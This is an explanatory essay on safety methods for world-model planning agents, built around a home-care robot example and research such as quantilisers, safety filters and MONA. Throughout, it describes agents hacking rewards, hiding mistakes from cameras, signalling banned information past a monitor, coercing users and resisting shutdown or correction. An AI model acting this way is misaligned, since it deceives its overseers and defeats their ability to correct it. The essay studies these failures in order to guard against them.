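Pessimism also makes the robot reject good but unfamiliar plans. Suppose plan D, taking the resident to a concert in the park, has a true cost of 2.0. If the networks estimate its cost correctly on average but with a spread of 1.2, its adjusted cost is 4.4, so the robot stays in and cooks instead. Ratings of similar outings would reduce the spread, but they would have to be collected first.

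### Staying close to known behaviour

Engineers can also penalise unfamiliar states, for example by adding −β ln p(s) to the cost of each state s, where p(s) is the state's probability under a model of recorded behaviour and β sets the strength of the penalty. This could rule out the doctored video even if every cost network gave it a low cost, because no carer in the recordings played one. But p also comes from a trained model, and a thorough search may find strange states to which this model gives a high probability.

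Jessica Taylor proposed a different approach in *Quantilizers* (2015). A quantiliser draws plans from a trusted source, such as a model that imitates carers, ranks them by the learned cost, and picks one at random from the best fraction q. If q is 1%, each plan in the best hundredth is picked in proportion to how often the source proposes it, and an even lower learned cost doesn't raise its chance.

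If the imitation model proposes the doctored video once in 100,000 plans, a quantiliser with q = 1% picks the video at most once in 1,000. For a robot that makes a plan every ten minutes, twelve hours a day, this is about once a fortnight. A planner that always took the best score would pick the video every time its search found it. More generally,

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1 / q) × expected harm of the trusted source

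The inequality holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, so engineers don't need a detector for any of them.

This guarantee reduces the robot's performance. If the plans' scores are normally distributed, a plan drawn from the best 1% scores on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 scores 3.9 above it. The guarantee also depends heavily on how safe the source is. If one in 200 of the imitated plans leads to a fall, up to half of the quantiliser's plans could. The guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of choices. Picking each of ten successive actions from the best tenth could make a harmful sequence up to ten billion times more likely than under the source.

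Byrnes thinks making an AI avoid out-of-the-box ideas may be a promising research direction, but he doesn't know how to turn it into a workable plan. He argues that the most obvious versions would also cripple the AI's ability to learn, make new connections and do research. His objection is strongest for an AI meant to invent things, since a useful invention is by definition something the training data didn't contain.

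A home-care robot has less need to be original, but it may still encounter changes such as a new stove or a puppy. A robot that stopped at every such change would be safe but irritating, and its owners would probably ask the engineers to lower β until it was useful again. Nobody would know whether the reduced penalty could still prevent serious mistakes.

### Putting harm under a separate limit

In a weighted sum, enough of one good thing can pay for any harm, which is how 51 minutes of praise could buy a scald. Constrained planning prevents such trades by adding up harm separately. The planner minimises the ordinary total J as before, but only over plans that satisfy

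h(s₁) + h(s₂) + … + h(sₙ) + V_h(sₙ) ≤ d

where h is the predicted harm at each step, V_h is a critic's estimate of the harm still to come, and d is the limit. A plan that exceeds d is out, however much praise it would earn.

The limit covers only what h measures. If h counts burns and falls, the doctored video stays well within the limit, because the resident misses her dinner but isn't burned and doesn't fall.

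The limit d is hard to choose. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, tried several fixed limits with simulated robots that had to do a task without safety violations, which the simulator counted. With a very low limit, the robot hardly explored and learned almost nothing. With higher limits, violations rose steeply. The planner looked only three steps ahead, so a limit of one violation per plan could allow about 70 in an episode of 200 steps. Adding the critic's long-term estimate delayed learning, because an untrained robot behaves badly and the critic at first predicted many violations. Progress began only after these predictions had fallen below the limit.

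Their method, SPOWL, adjusts the limit as the robot learns. It trains a cautious policy alongside the world model and uses that policy as a standard for the planner:

- The world model predicts the results of action sequences from the policy and of other, randomly varied sequences.
- The planner calculates the average reward and the average number of violations for the policy's own sequences.
- It keeps the sequences that do at least as well on both counts, and builds its plan from those with the highest reward.
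- The robot takes the plan's first action only if the critics rate it no worse than the policy's action for reward and for violations. Otherwise it follows the policy.

In the experiments, more than 60% of SPOWL's actions came from the planner. The table compares SPOWL with TD-MPC2, a similar planner that ignores safety, and SafeDreamer, an earlier safe planner. The figures are averages per episode after five million training steps.

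| Task | SPOWL: reward | SPOWL: violations | TD-MPC2: reward | TD-MPC2: violations | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 26.9 | 1.5 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Simple robot, reach goals, harder version | 13.7 | 4.8 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 10.0 | 5.4 | 33.4 | 103.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Four-legged "ant", reach goals | 38.9 | 2.0 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

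Safety cost SPOWL only 2% of the reward in the easiest task but 70% in the button task. SafeDreamer committed fewer violations in the last three tasks, mostly while achieving very little. (Its developers had tested it on camera images, and this comparison gave it sensor readings instead, which may have put it at a disadvantage.)

The table leaves out the violations SPOWL committed during training. In the easiest task, it averaged 0.0133 violations per step, or about 66,500 in total. The researchers name early violations as an important limitation. They do no damage in a simulator, but a robot could not learn about a resident's hip through violations that could injure the resident.

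Latyshev and colleagues also tested pessimism about harm, using an ensemble of networks to predict violations. When they trained the networks towards the highest estimate in the ensemble, the predictions became too high and the robot performed worse. Training them towards the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, so they chose the average. When they used the highest estimate to train the policy rather than the networks, the robot generally became safer, but in two tasks it lost reward without committing fewer violations.

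### Learning what to forbid

A simulator can count violations because a programmer has defined them. For a home, engineers might infer some limits from what people avoid doing. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) infer constraints by starting with a known cost function and looking for low-cost behaviour that the demonstrator never shows.

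A carer carrying a hot pan to the table might have two routes. The short one, just behind the resident's chair, has a cost of 1, and the long one has a cost of 2. The maximum-entropy model predicts that the carer will take the short route 73% of the time. If all ten recorded trips follow the long route, their combined probability under the model is about one in 500,000. Forbidding the short route raises this probability to 1, so the algorithm infers that the short route is forbidden. It keeps adding whichever ban makes the recorded trips most probable, and stops when another ban would raise their probability only slightly.

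A ban learned this way can carry over to new tasks, since the space behind the chair is just as dangerous when the robot is carrying a kettle. But a very high cost for the short way would explain the ten trips almost as well as a ban, so we can't tell from the recordings whether an emergency would justify taking it. A laundry basket might also have blocked the short way that week. And the algorithm learns nothing about dangerous actions that people had no reason to take. Carers don't leave the gas on unlit, but this is hardly evidence of a rule, because the known cost gives them no reason to do it.

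Another project took its prohibitions from moral judgements. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the moral significance of what players could do in 25 text adventure games. An agent normally chose the action with the highest estimated value, Q(a). The researchers added a language model trained on people's moral judgements, which estimated the probability p that an action was wrong, and changed the value to

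Q′(a) = Q(a) − γ if p > τ, and Q(a) otherwise

where τ is a threshold and γ is the penalty. With a large enough γ, this is effectively a ban. The agents behaved immorally less often and did about as well in the games as before.

A current language model would judge such actions much more reliably than one from 2021. But a robot's actions don't come with a written description, so another network would have to turn predicted latent states into sentences for the moral scorer. The scorer could not penalize anything those sentences left out.

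### Safety filters in latent space

A filter can check a robot's actions while the robot is working, whatever planner or policy proposed them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that works on a world model's latent states, so it can cover failures, such as spills, that are hard to write as a formula. A classifier learns from labelled examples to give each latent state z a margin, ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure.

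Refusing failures isn't enough, because by the time one is a step away it may be too late to avoid it. The filter therefore also learns a value,

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′))

where z′ is the state that follows action a. V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it does everything it can to stay safe. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

For example, the home-care robot is walking quickly with a bowl of hot soup. Its current margin is 0.6. If it keeps its speed, V for the next state is −0.2, because the robot could no longer stop before the edge of the rug. If it slows down, V for the next state is 0.1. V for the current state is therefore min(0.6, 0.1) = 0.1. A filter with a threshold of zero blocks the robot from keeping its speed and switches control to a separately trained safe policy, which slows it down.

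The filter learns V from futures that the world model generates, so the world model's errors carry over to the filter. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a robot is in an unfamiliar situation near a failure, and the world model predicts that the robot will suddenly jump to somewhere safe. A filter that relies on such predictions will let the robot go ahead.

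An ensemble of world models might reveal these errors. UNISafe, an existing filter, treats states as unsafe when its ensemble disagrees about them. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie*, using a simulated car whose world model had learned from 1,500 drives on normal ground. They then added a slippery area where the car went 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low everywhere, although its predictions in that area were wrong, and the car hit an obstacle. All the networks had learned from the same normal ground, just as the cost networks in the earlier example had all learned from the same ratings. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusted its threshold by checking whether its value estimates were consistent with one another. It also failed, because the estimates were consistent with an incorrect world model.

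Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what happens next. If the world model predicted the latent state ẑ and the encoder then computes z from the new camera image, the error is ‖z − ẑ‖. The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius q, and scores the next predicted state by the worst value within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = the lowest V(z) for any z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

The radius grows when errors exceed it, up to a maximum set from earlier drives, and shrinks when they don't. In the test, the errors rose as the car entered the slippery area, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested the filter in a simulated manipulation task and on a real robot. They report significantly fewer failures than with earlier filters, without much loss in completed tasks.

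They prove that errors will exceed the radius only about as often as the engineers allow, provided new drives resemble the earlier ones. The proof covers prediction errors, not accidents. If the classifier doesn't count a frightened resident as a failure, the filter won't intervene even when her fright is predicted accurately. The filter also becomes more cautious only after a bad prediction, although it begins each run with the largest radius. That added caution would help little if a robot's first sign of a wet floor was slipping on it.

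A filter that refuses every action is perfectly safe, so its quality depends on how many safe actions it allows. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calculate how many safe actions are lost because of the latent states. They sort recorded actions into cells of similar latent states and actions. If a filter makes one decision per cell and has to refuse every recorded unsafe action, it must also refuse all the safe actions in the same cells. They call the share of safe actions lost this way the overlap.

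Here is an invented record of the robot handing over mugs. Its latent states don't register whether a drink is hot.

| Cell | Safe handovers | Unsafe handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Empty mug | 60 | 0 |
| Full mug, robot moving slowly | 30 | 1 |
| Full mug, robot moving fast | 10 | 9 |

The overlap is (30 + 10) / 100, or 40%. Three quarters of that loss comes from a single scald in the second cell. A real filter can make finer decisions than one per cell, but no classifier can separate a hot drink from a lukewarm one if both produce the same latent state. A world model's encoder is trained for prediction, and it can do that well while discarding details that matter only for safety.

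Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task. They used the labels to train a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, to help train the world model itself, or to train a separate encoder just for the filter. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. This is only one task, but the result suggests that LeCun's guardrails might work better with a separate encoding of the camera image than with the planner's latent states.

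The researchers used conformal calibration to give all three filters the same limit, δ, on the chance of missing an unsafe action. Each filter gives every action a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers score n unsafe actions not used in training and take the kth-lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 199 unsafe actions and δ = 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and a new unsafe action has at most a 5% chance of getting through.

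For a limit of δ, the calculation needs at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe examples, which means 19 for a 5% limit and 999 for 0.1%. Somebody has to record or simulate each one. The limit holds only if future dangerous events come from the same distribution as these examples. A new cost function would make the planner propose different actions, so the engineers would have to calibrate the filter again.

### Short horizons with human approval

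Some of the worst plans need several steps. In the earlier example with the broken plate, the robot might first turn the kitchen camera to the wall, which achieves nothing in itself, and then sweep the pieces under a cupboard. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this multi-step reward hacking, where reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. The paper aims to prevent it without anyone having to recognise it.

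An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected future rewards

so if turning the camera leads to higher rewards later, it learns to turn the camera. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the second term:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the results. The agent can still learn to chop vegetables for a dinner an hour away, because the overseer understands why that helps. She has no reason to approve of turning the camera, and the higher rewards that follow don't count towards that action. This works even if she suspects nothing, as long as the action doesn't look useful to her.

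In the planning formula, MONA would reduce the horizon to one step and replace V, the critic's estimate, with a person's forecast. LeCun's critic learns from the costs that followed, so it could learn to predict low costs after the cameras are turned. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA by training agents, but did not test it with a planner like LeCun's.

In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model earned reward both for writing correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that a poor program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

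In the second, the model rewrote loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became much less accurate when the researchers swapped the nationalities, which confirmed that it was using them. The MONA model's accuracy hardly changed.

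In the third experiment, a simple grid game, the agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

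These settings are small, and the researchers designed them to make cheating possible. The cheating came back in the loan task when they replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the copy responded to that tone. Approval therefore has to depend on whether an action seems sensible beforehand, not on how well it turns out. ReQueST's raters watch imagined results, which makes their judgements better informed but could bring back some of the incentive that MONA removes.

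MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as the doctored video, which only the overseer's good sense would stop. An agent could also learn to describe its actions persuasively. MONA also keeps agents from learning good plans that people can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder until they saw how the game developed. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues propose the method for future systems whose strategies people may not understand. They don't recommend it for the AI systems of early 2025, because ordinary monitoring could still catch most problems.

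Asking a person to approve every step would also be slow, so engineers would probably train a network to predict their approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in the grid game. In the published data, agents cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA and perfect approval. The best agent trained on learned approval never cheated either, but mostly because it failed at the task, doing what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs, and better approval models may do much better.

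### Are guardrails safe by design?

LeCun wants agents that are safe by design, and his 2026 slides describe the guardrail costs as implementing "safety constraints". This leaves open whether a guardrail is a limit or one more cost in the sum. If crossing it adds 10 to the guardrail cost and takes 12 off the task cost, a planner that minimizes the sum will cross it. A large enough weight on the guardrail cost would prevent that, as would a separate limit like d.

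*Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on the 2022 paper, points out that LeCun doesn't specify what the guardrail terms are or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. It also identifies an advantage of his design. The agent makes explicit plans, unlike a network that maps situations directly to actions, so engineers who understood the agent's latent states could check each plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent acted.

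One commenter asked which terms could make the agent safe. He thought limits on the agent's internal workings would either be too weak or severely impair it. Defining a limit in terms of people requires identifying them in a world model that may be hard to interpret and may keep changing.

LeCun's claim is strongest for physical limits. Engineers can cap the force of a robot's grip, measure it with a sensor, and have the motor controller enforce the cap even if the planner is wrong. Enforcing a rule against distressing the resident requires the world model to predict the situation and a detector to recognise distress in the prediction. If the world model correctly predicts 90% of distressing situations and the detector recognises 95% of those, the guardrail catches about 86%. The planner then looks for the lowest-cost plan among those that remain, so it may choose the missed ones far more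 often than a random choice would. Khattar and colleagues saw unsafe choices increase this way when their robot, which discarded every plan with a predicted violation, searched through more candidates.

A guardrail therefore makes an agent safe by design only if its world model and detector are reliable on the plans the planner prefers. According to the commentary on LeCun's paper, such reliability is likely to be expensive. It cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99% to 99.99% would cost a hundred times as much. It suggests that the cost might rise even faster for increasingly capable agents.

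## Should the learned cost be frozen or go on learning?

Freezing a learned cost preserves its mistakes, but letting it go on learning may add new ones. With a frozen rating model, the home-care robot would go on playing the doctored video every evening. A model that learned from the resident's complaints might correct the error within a week, but the robot's cost would then depend on whether she complained, which the robot can influence.

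### What freezing protects

LeCun rules out both training the intrinsic cost and changing it externally, in a passage quoted in Byrnes's essay on his paper. He was worried about collapse and drift, but freezing also guards against tampering, in which an agent changes the feedback that trains its cost. Suppose the resident rates each evening from 1 to 10 and the network trains on her ratings overnight. If the robot keeps asking until she gives it a 9, the network learns to give a 9 to an evening of pestering. With a frozen network, the robot gains nothing by pressing her for a high rating, although it can still gain by coaxing her to smile for the camera.

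The incentive to tamper depends on which version of the cost the planner uses to score the future. A planner that scores next month's evenings with the cost it will have next month gains by training that cost to be low for everything. If it uses today's cost instead, it gains by preventing corrections. Today's cost assigns 1.0 to the video and 3.0 to cooking, so a correction that sends the robot back to the kitchen adds 2.0 to every later evening, or 60 over a month. That would justify considerable effort to keep the resident from complaining. Either planner would have to predict how feedback changes the cost, which a robot that looks three steps ahead can't do but an agent that plans over months might.

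Freezing the network removes both incentives only if nobody intends to replace it later. If someone does, a planner that uses the current cost still has a reason to prevent the replacement. But a network that is never replaced keeps its errors permanently. Peter McCluskey, who suggested building the cost from a video predictor, wrote that if he were making such a module immutable, he would pray for a "highly multipolar scenario", meaning a world with many powerful AI systems, where the errors of any one would presumably matter less.

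### A frozen function of changing inputs

LeCun's cost module takes latent states as input, and the networks that produce those states go on learning. Suppose a latent state has only two numbers. When the engineers freeze the cost, the first number represents the resident's comfort and the second represents how much she is moving. The frozen score is the first number. After months of further learning, the two numbers have changed places, so the frozen score now measures how much she is moving.

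| Scene | Latent state before | Score before | Latent state after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, sitting quietly | (8, 1) | 8 | (1, 8) | 1 |
| Distressed, pacing the room | (2, 9) | 2 | (9, 2) | 9 |

The robot now prefers her to be distressed, although nobody has changed the cost. The world model predicts as well as before, because self-supervised training doesn't determine which number represents what. More generally, if learning turns every latent state z into Rz, where R is an invertible matrix, a linear score with weights w stays the same only if the weights become (R⁻¹)ᵀw. The engineers would therefore have to change the cost to keep the robot's preferences fixed.

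In a real network, the meanings of thousands of numbers would probably shift gradually, rather than two numbers simply swapping. Some information that the cost relied on might also disappear.

The engineers could freeze the labels instead of the weights. They would keep the clips that people rated, run them through the updated encoder, and fit the classifier again. This restores the old judgements about the old clips, but the labels don't cover anything the world model has learned to represent since. Or the engineers could give the cost its own encoder that never changes, much as Mootz and colleagues gave their safety filter a separate one. The planner would then need predictions in that encoder's representation, and the engineers would have to update whatever produced those predictions as the rest of the world model changed.

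Roman Leventov, replying to Byrnes, argued that mutability is a matter of degree. In his view, an "immutable" module is one that learns very slowly, when engineers choose what goes into the next version of the AI. He proposed that the intrinsic cost change this way, "with governance and caution", and that the upper levels of the world model, which represent the most abstract features of a situation, change just as slowly. The critic, the tools that translate latent states into text, and people's understanding of the AI could then keep up with the changes. Leventov thought that even a new version every six months might be too fast. He suggested that the upper levels should not change much over any five-year period, which he considered the shortest realistic time for the public to adjust to an alien kind of mind. He later expanded his replies into a separate post, *H-JEPA might be technically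 alignable in a modified form*, which suggests changes to LeCun's architecture.

Under this scheme, the lower levels could still learn about a new stove. But if the resident developed dementia, the robot might need a new abstract concept to understand her behaviour, which it couldn't get until the next reviewed version. Slow change also makes errors easier to catch, but someone still has to check for them. The swap of comfort and movement would do the same damage over five years as over five months if nobody re-tested the cost.

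### A reward that the user corrects

David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose ideas about learning from experience prompted Byrnes's second critique, want the reward itself to keep learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores an action without seeing its results. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They would rather have a person judge the result, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was good. Their agents would learn from measured consequences, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, profits, or how tired a person says she feels after exercise.

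No single measurement suits every request, so a neural network would select and combine them. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and returns one number, the reward. For the request "improve my fitness", that number might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and her reports adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. They give no formula, but one way to write it is

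lower level: π*(θ) = the behaviour π that maximises R_θ(π)

upper level: θ* = the settings θ that maximise U(π*(θ))

where R_θ is the reward under the network's settings θ, and U is the user's satisfaction with the behaviour that results.

For the fitness request, let the reward be

R = θ₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + θ₂ × (extra hours of sleep) + θ₃ × (extra thousands of steps)

with all three weights starting at 1. The agent compares two plans, and the numbers are invented daily averages.

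| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Extra sleep | Extra steps | Reward with weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward with weights 1, 3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard runs late in the evening | 3 | −1 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Morning walks and an earlier bedtime | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 |

The agent starts by recommending the runs. After a week of bad nights, the user rates her satisfaction at 3 out of 10, so the upper level tries other weights. With a weight of 3 on sleep and 0.5 on steps, the agent recommends the walks, and her rating rises to 8. One rating has changed the behavior of a system that may collect 10,000 readings a week from her fitness tracker. Silver and Sutton see this as an advantage, because a little human data can guide a lot of autonomous learning. But the agent also acts for a week between ratings on weights that may be wrong.

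This agent can also be a planner. Silver and Sutton suggest giving it a world model that predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would respond if the agent recommended a local gym or a health podcast. The model would also predict her future conversations with the agent, presumably including her complaints.

They count the adjustable reward as a safety benefit. A fixed system can become unsuited to a changing world, whereas theirs could notice that it was distressing people and adapt. In their version of the standard example, an AI told to make paperclips changes its reward when people show signs of concern, before it has used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set one another when somebody exploits them. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and accept that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people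 fewer chances to intervene.

Experiments in simple settings support continuing to update a learned reward. In their 2017 work on human preferences, Christiano, Leike and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward network then captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned not to lose points but not how to score them, which produced endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training lets people see and correct behaviour that emerged after it began. But Atari agents have no way to influence the people who judge them, so these experiments don't cover agents that can.

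### Gaming the signals and the feedback

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that there is a bad way to raise every measured signal. For example, an agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker or drug her to make her sleep longer. It could also force her to exercise under threat of death and stop anyone from switching the agent off.

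Suppose the paint shaker adds 50,000 steps a day. It would earn a reward of 50 with the first set of weights and 25 with the second, far more than runs or walks earn. The upper level could cut the weight on steps to 0.1, which would reduce the shaker's reward to 5 and put the walks just ahead at 5.3, but a faster shaker would overtake them. If the upper level removed steps from the reward altogether, the agent would tamper with the sleep sensor instead.

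Byrnes imagines an upper level that adjusts 100 such weights in response to two buttons, "good" and "bad". He calls the possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every one of them leads a capable agent to do something dangerous, a clever method of choosing among them won't help. Silver and Sutton's network could be more flexible than a weighted sum, since it can also take the agent's conversations with the user as input. It might learn to ignore steps that arrive while she is asleep. Byrnes would reply that any such rule also has exceptions that an agent could find.

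The user's feedback has the same weakness. Silver said on a podcast that a system that responded to people's distress and happiness would stop before it covered the world in paperclips, though making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress can force people to hide them, or change the people. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that human feedback could instead be the agent's single overall reward. The agent would then gain directly from a high rating, however it got it. When the two levels are separate, the lower one pursues only the current reward, so it gains from controlling feedback only if it can foresee how feedback will change that reward.

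Only a powerful agent can coerce people, but even a weak one can slightly distort their feedback. The home-care robot could learn to ask for the resident's rating just after dinner, when she is usually in a good mood. If that raised her average rating from 6 to 7, the upper level would record an improvement even though her care hadn't changed.

Another commenter thought developers would have to solve this problem anyway, since an AI that writes impressive papers with false results isn't much use. Byrnes proposed an easy workaround in which the user has a reward button and presses it only when she is sure she won't regret it, for instance after the money the AI earned has sat in her account for a while. An undo option could reverse the training from any press she later regretted. He thinks this could produce very profitable agents until one became able to seize the button. It would work much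 less well for research on AI safety, where people can be convinced by a wrong answer and never find out. A company could therefore have a commercially successful agent without solving the problem that worries him.

### When the correction comes too late

Byrnes accepts that a critic that keeps learning will correct most of its mistakes after the robot acts on them, but he identifies two kinds it may never correct.

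Continued learning corrects the critic only after a mistake, which is too late if the action can't be undone. If the robot gives the resident a double dose of her heart medicine because the critic predicted a calm evening, the update will protect only later residents. Byrnes gives the examples of an AI that copies itself out of the laboratory and one that edits its own reward function. After either, the developers may no longer be able to correct the critic.

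The other involves situations the agent avoids. If the critic wrongly predicts a terrible cost for helping in the bathroom, the robot will stay out of the bathroom and never discover the error. People sometimes avoid an experience on purpose because it would change what they want. They refuse an addictive drug, for example, because their brains would reward it and they don't want to start craving it. Some alcoholics go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is good for the person, but engineers who rely on the reward function to control an agent would not want the agent to change its own rewards.

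### Test, repair and test again

The engineering answer to these worries is to test for failures and fix them before they become serious. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* compares this to making self-driving cars safe. Engineers can understand and debug each component of a car, but the interactions between the components and the road require constant testing and backup systems. For an agent like LeCun's, the essay recommends simulations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A commenter there attributes an "empirical, iterative approach" to LeCun. Another, after reading part of a 2019 online argument between LeCun and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, concluded that LeCun thinks in terms of safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly.

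Byrnes agrees that this works today. He calls it "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train the agent, see what it does, and, if that isn't what they wanted, change the reward or the training environment and try again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by circling the same targets. Its developers could reward it for passing waypoints along the course, or remove the targets.

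Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to shut it down or edit it will treat that as an obstacle and prepare for it, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It may behave well until the programmers can no longer interfere. A thousand days of testing without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 0.3% a day, at 95% confidence, but that calculation assumes the agent behaves the same way in use as in tests. He also expects developers to patch any early signs of deception and congratulate themselves, which would remove the signs but leave their cause.

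This prediction is about agents more capable than those the loop has handled so far, and the danger depends on when patching would fail. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that if it fails only when AI is far better than people at research, there may be time to use AI to solve the problem. If it fails before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in better methods. The commenter's dangerous case is in between, when AI can automate its own development but not the work of making it safe. Another commenter replied that companies haven't learned the necessary lessons from past failures.

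Another reply is that an agent forms its values early, while it is still too weak to coerce anyone. Every attempt to bully a user then brings negative feedback, so by the time bullying would succeed, the agent no longer wants to do it. The commenter who raised this thought AI researchers might reasonably find it more convincing than Byrnes's examples of coercion. Byrnes objected that a good learning algorithm revises early lessons when conditions change, just as a chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad can later learn to sacrifice it.

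Suppose the critic has learned to assign a cost of 5 to ignoring a complaint. The robot then finds a way to ignore complaints without anyone noticing, and each time it does so, the critic moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual cost, which is zero. After 20 times, the estimate is down to 0.6. The critic keeps its original estimate only if something stops it from learning. The commenter expected a sufficiently coherent agent to do this itself, by protecting its existing values from further change. Byrnes agreed that this case is important. Such protection would preserve whatever values the agent had already acquired, good or bad.

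### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

Besides freezing the cost function, engineers can freeze the critic that learns from it. Byrnes (2025) discusses this choice in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where he distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but no new desire, whereas someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it also gains a desire to do it again. In LeCun's design, the first kind of learning changes the world model and the second changes the critic. Byrnes thinks that a powerful agent must keep learning about the world, but that its designers might be able to limit how its desires change.

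If designers never limit the learning, the agent's desires fit the reward ever more closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and it leads to the doctored video, the paint shaker and forced praise. His one consolation is that designers can inspect the reward function and ask what it would score highly. That is easier when the function is a short formula than when it is a network trained on ratings.

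Stopping the critic's training before it learns to exploit these mistakes would help only if it learned the intended desire first. Machine-learning engineers often stop training early because a network tends to learn broad patterns before accidental details, so the intended desire would have to be the simpler one. Byrnes doubts that it usually would be. He thinks an agent penalised for lying would learn "don't get caught" before "don't mislead people", because the penalty follows directly from somebody's annoyance. The robot that hides a dropped tablet would likewise first learn to keep the resident from finding it, and stopping early would preserve that desire instead of the intended one.

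Stopping the learning too soon, or under-sculpting, may leave the agent with desires that depend on which experiences came first, or even on the random numbers that started its training, which makes them hard to predict. Byrnes is more worried about vague concepts. Engineers might find the part of a network that represents "human flourishing", make it strongly desirable, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. He proposed a plan like this in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it. The concept of human flourishing is a bundle of associations that usually go together, and a new situation can separate them.

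Suppose the resident has dementia and asks when her late husband will be home. Honesty and comfort are both associated with flourishing, but here they conflict. A carer would imagine each answer and judge it by her own reaction. A robot with a frozen concept has no such reaction, so its choice may depend on accidents of how the concept formed. Byrnes thinks people underestimate this problem because "flourishing" partly means "good" to them. When they ask whether something counts as flourishing, they use all their moral judgement, and they assume the machine's concept would extend to new cases just as sensibly.

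A commenter on this essay objected that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from their training. Byrnes had partly answered this in a footnote. The internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so many strange scenarios aren't really new to a language model, and a question about dementia certainly isn't. He is concerned about situations created by future technology that nobody has written about, and no test on existing text can settle how a model would handle those. People who share this concern disagree about the consequences. Some expect an agent with frozen concepts to be as dangerous as one that exploits its reward, while others expect gradual mistakes or a future less good than it could have been.

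Byrnes offers no general solution. He prefers blocking some updates to blocking them all, and he thinks human compassion depends partly on such a mechanism. But someone has to decide which updates to block. If the resident stops complaining about the doctored video, she may have come to enjoy it, or she may have given up. The critic should learn from her silence only if she has come to enjoy the video, but it receives the same feedback either way.

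## Can an agent be given social drives like those of humans?

Most carers go on caring about the people they look after, even though nobody decides which experiences may change the carers' desires. Human social drives are therefore an obvious model for engineers who don't know which updates to block. LeCun's 2022 list of intrinsic costs includes some social drives, such as pleasure in company and distress at human pain. But it also includes drives that concern only the robot, and the planner adds all the costs together.

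### When the robot's needs compete with people's

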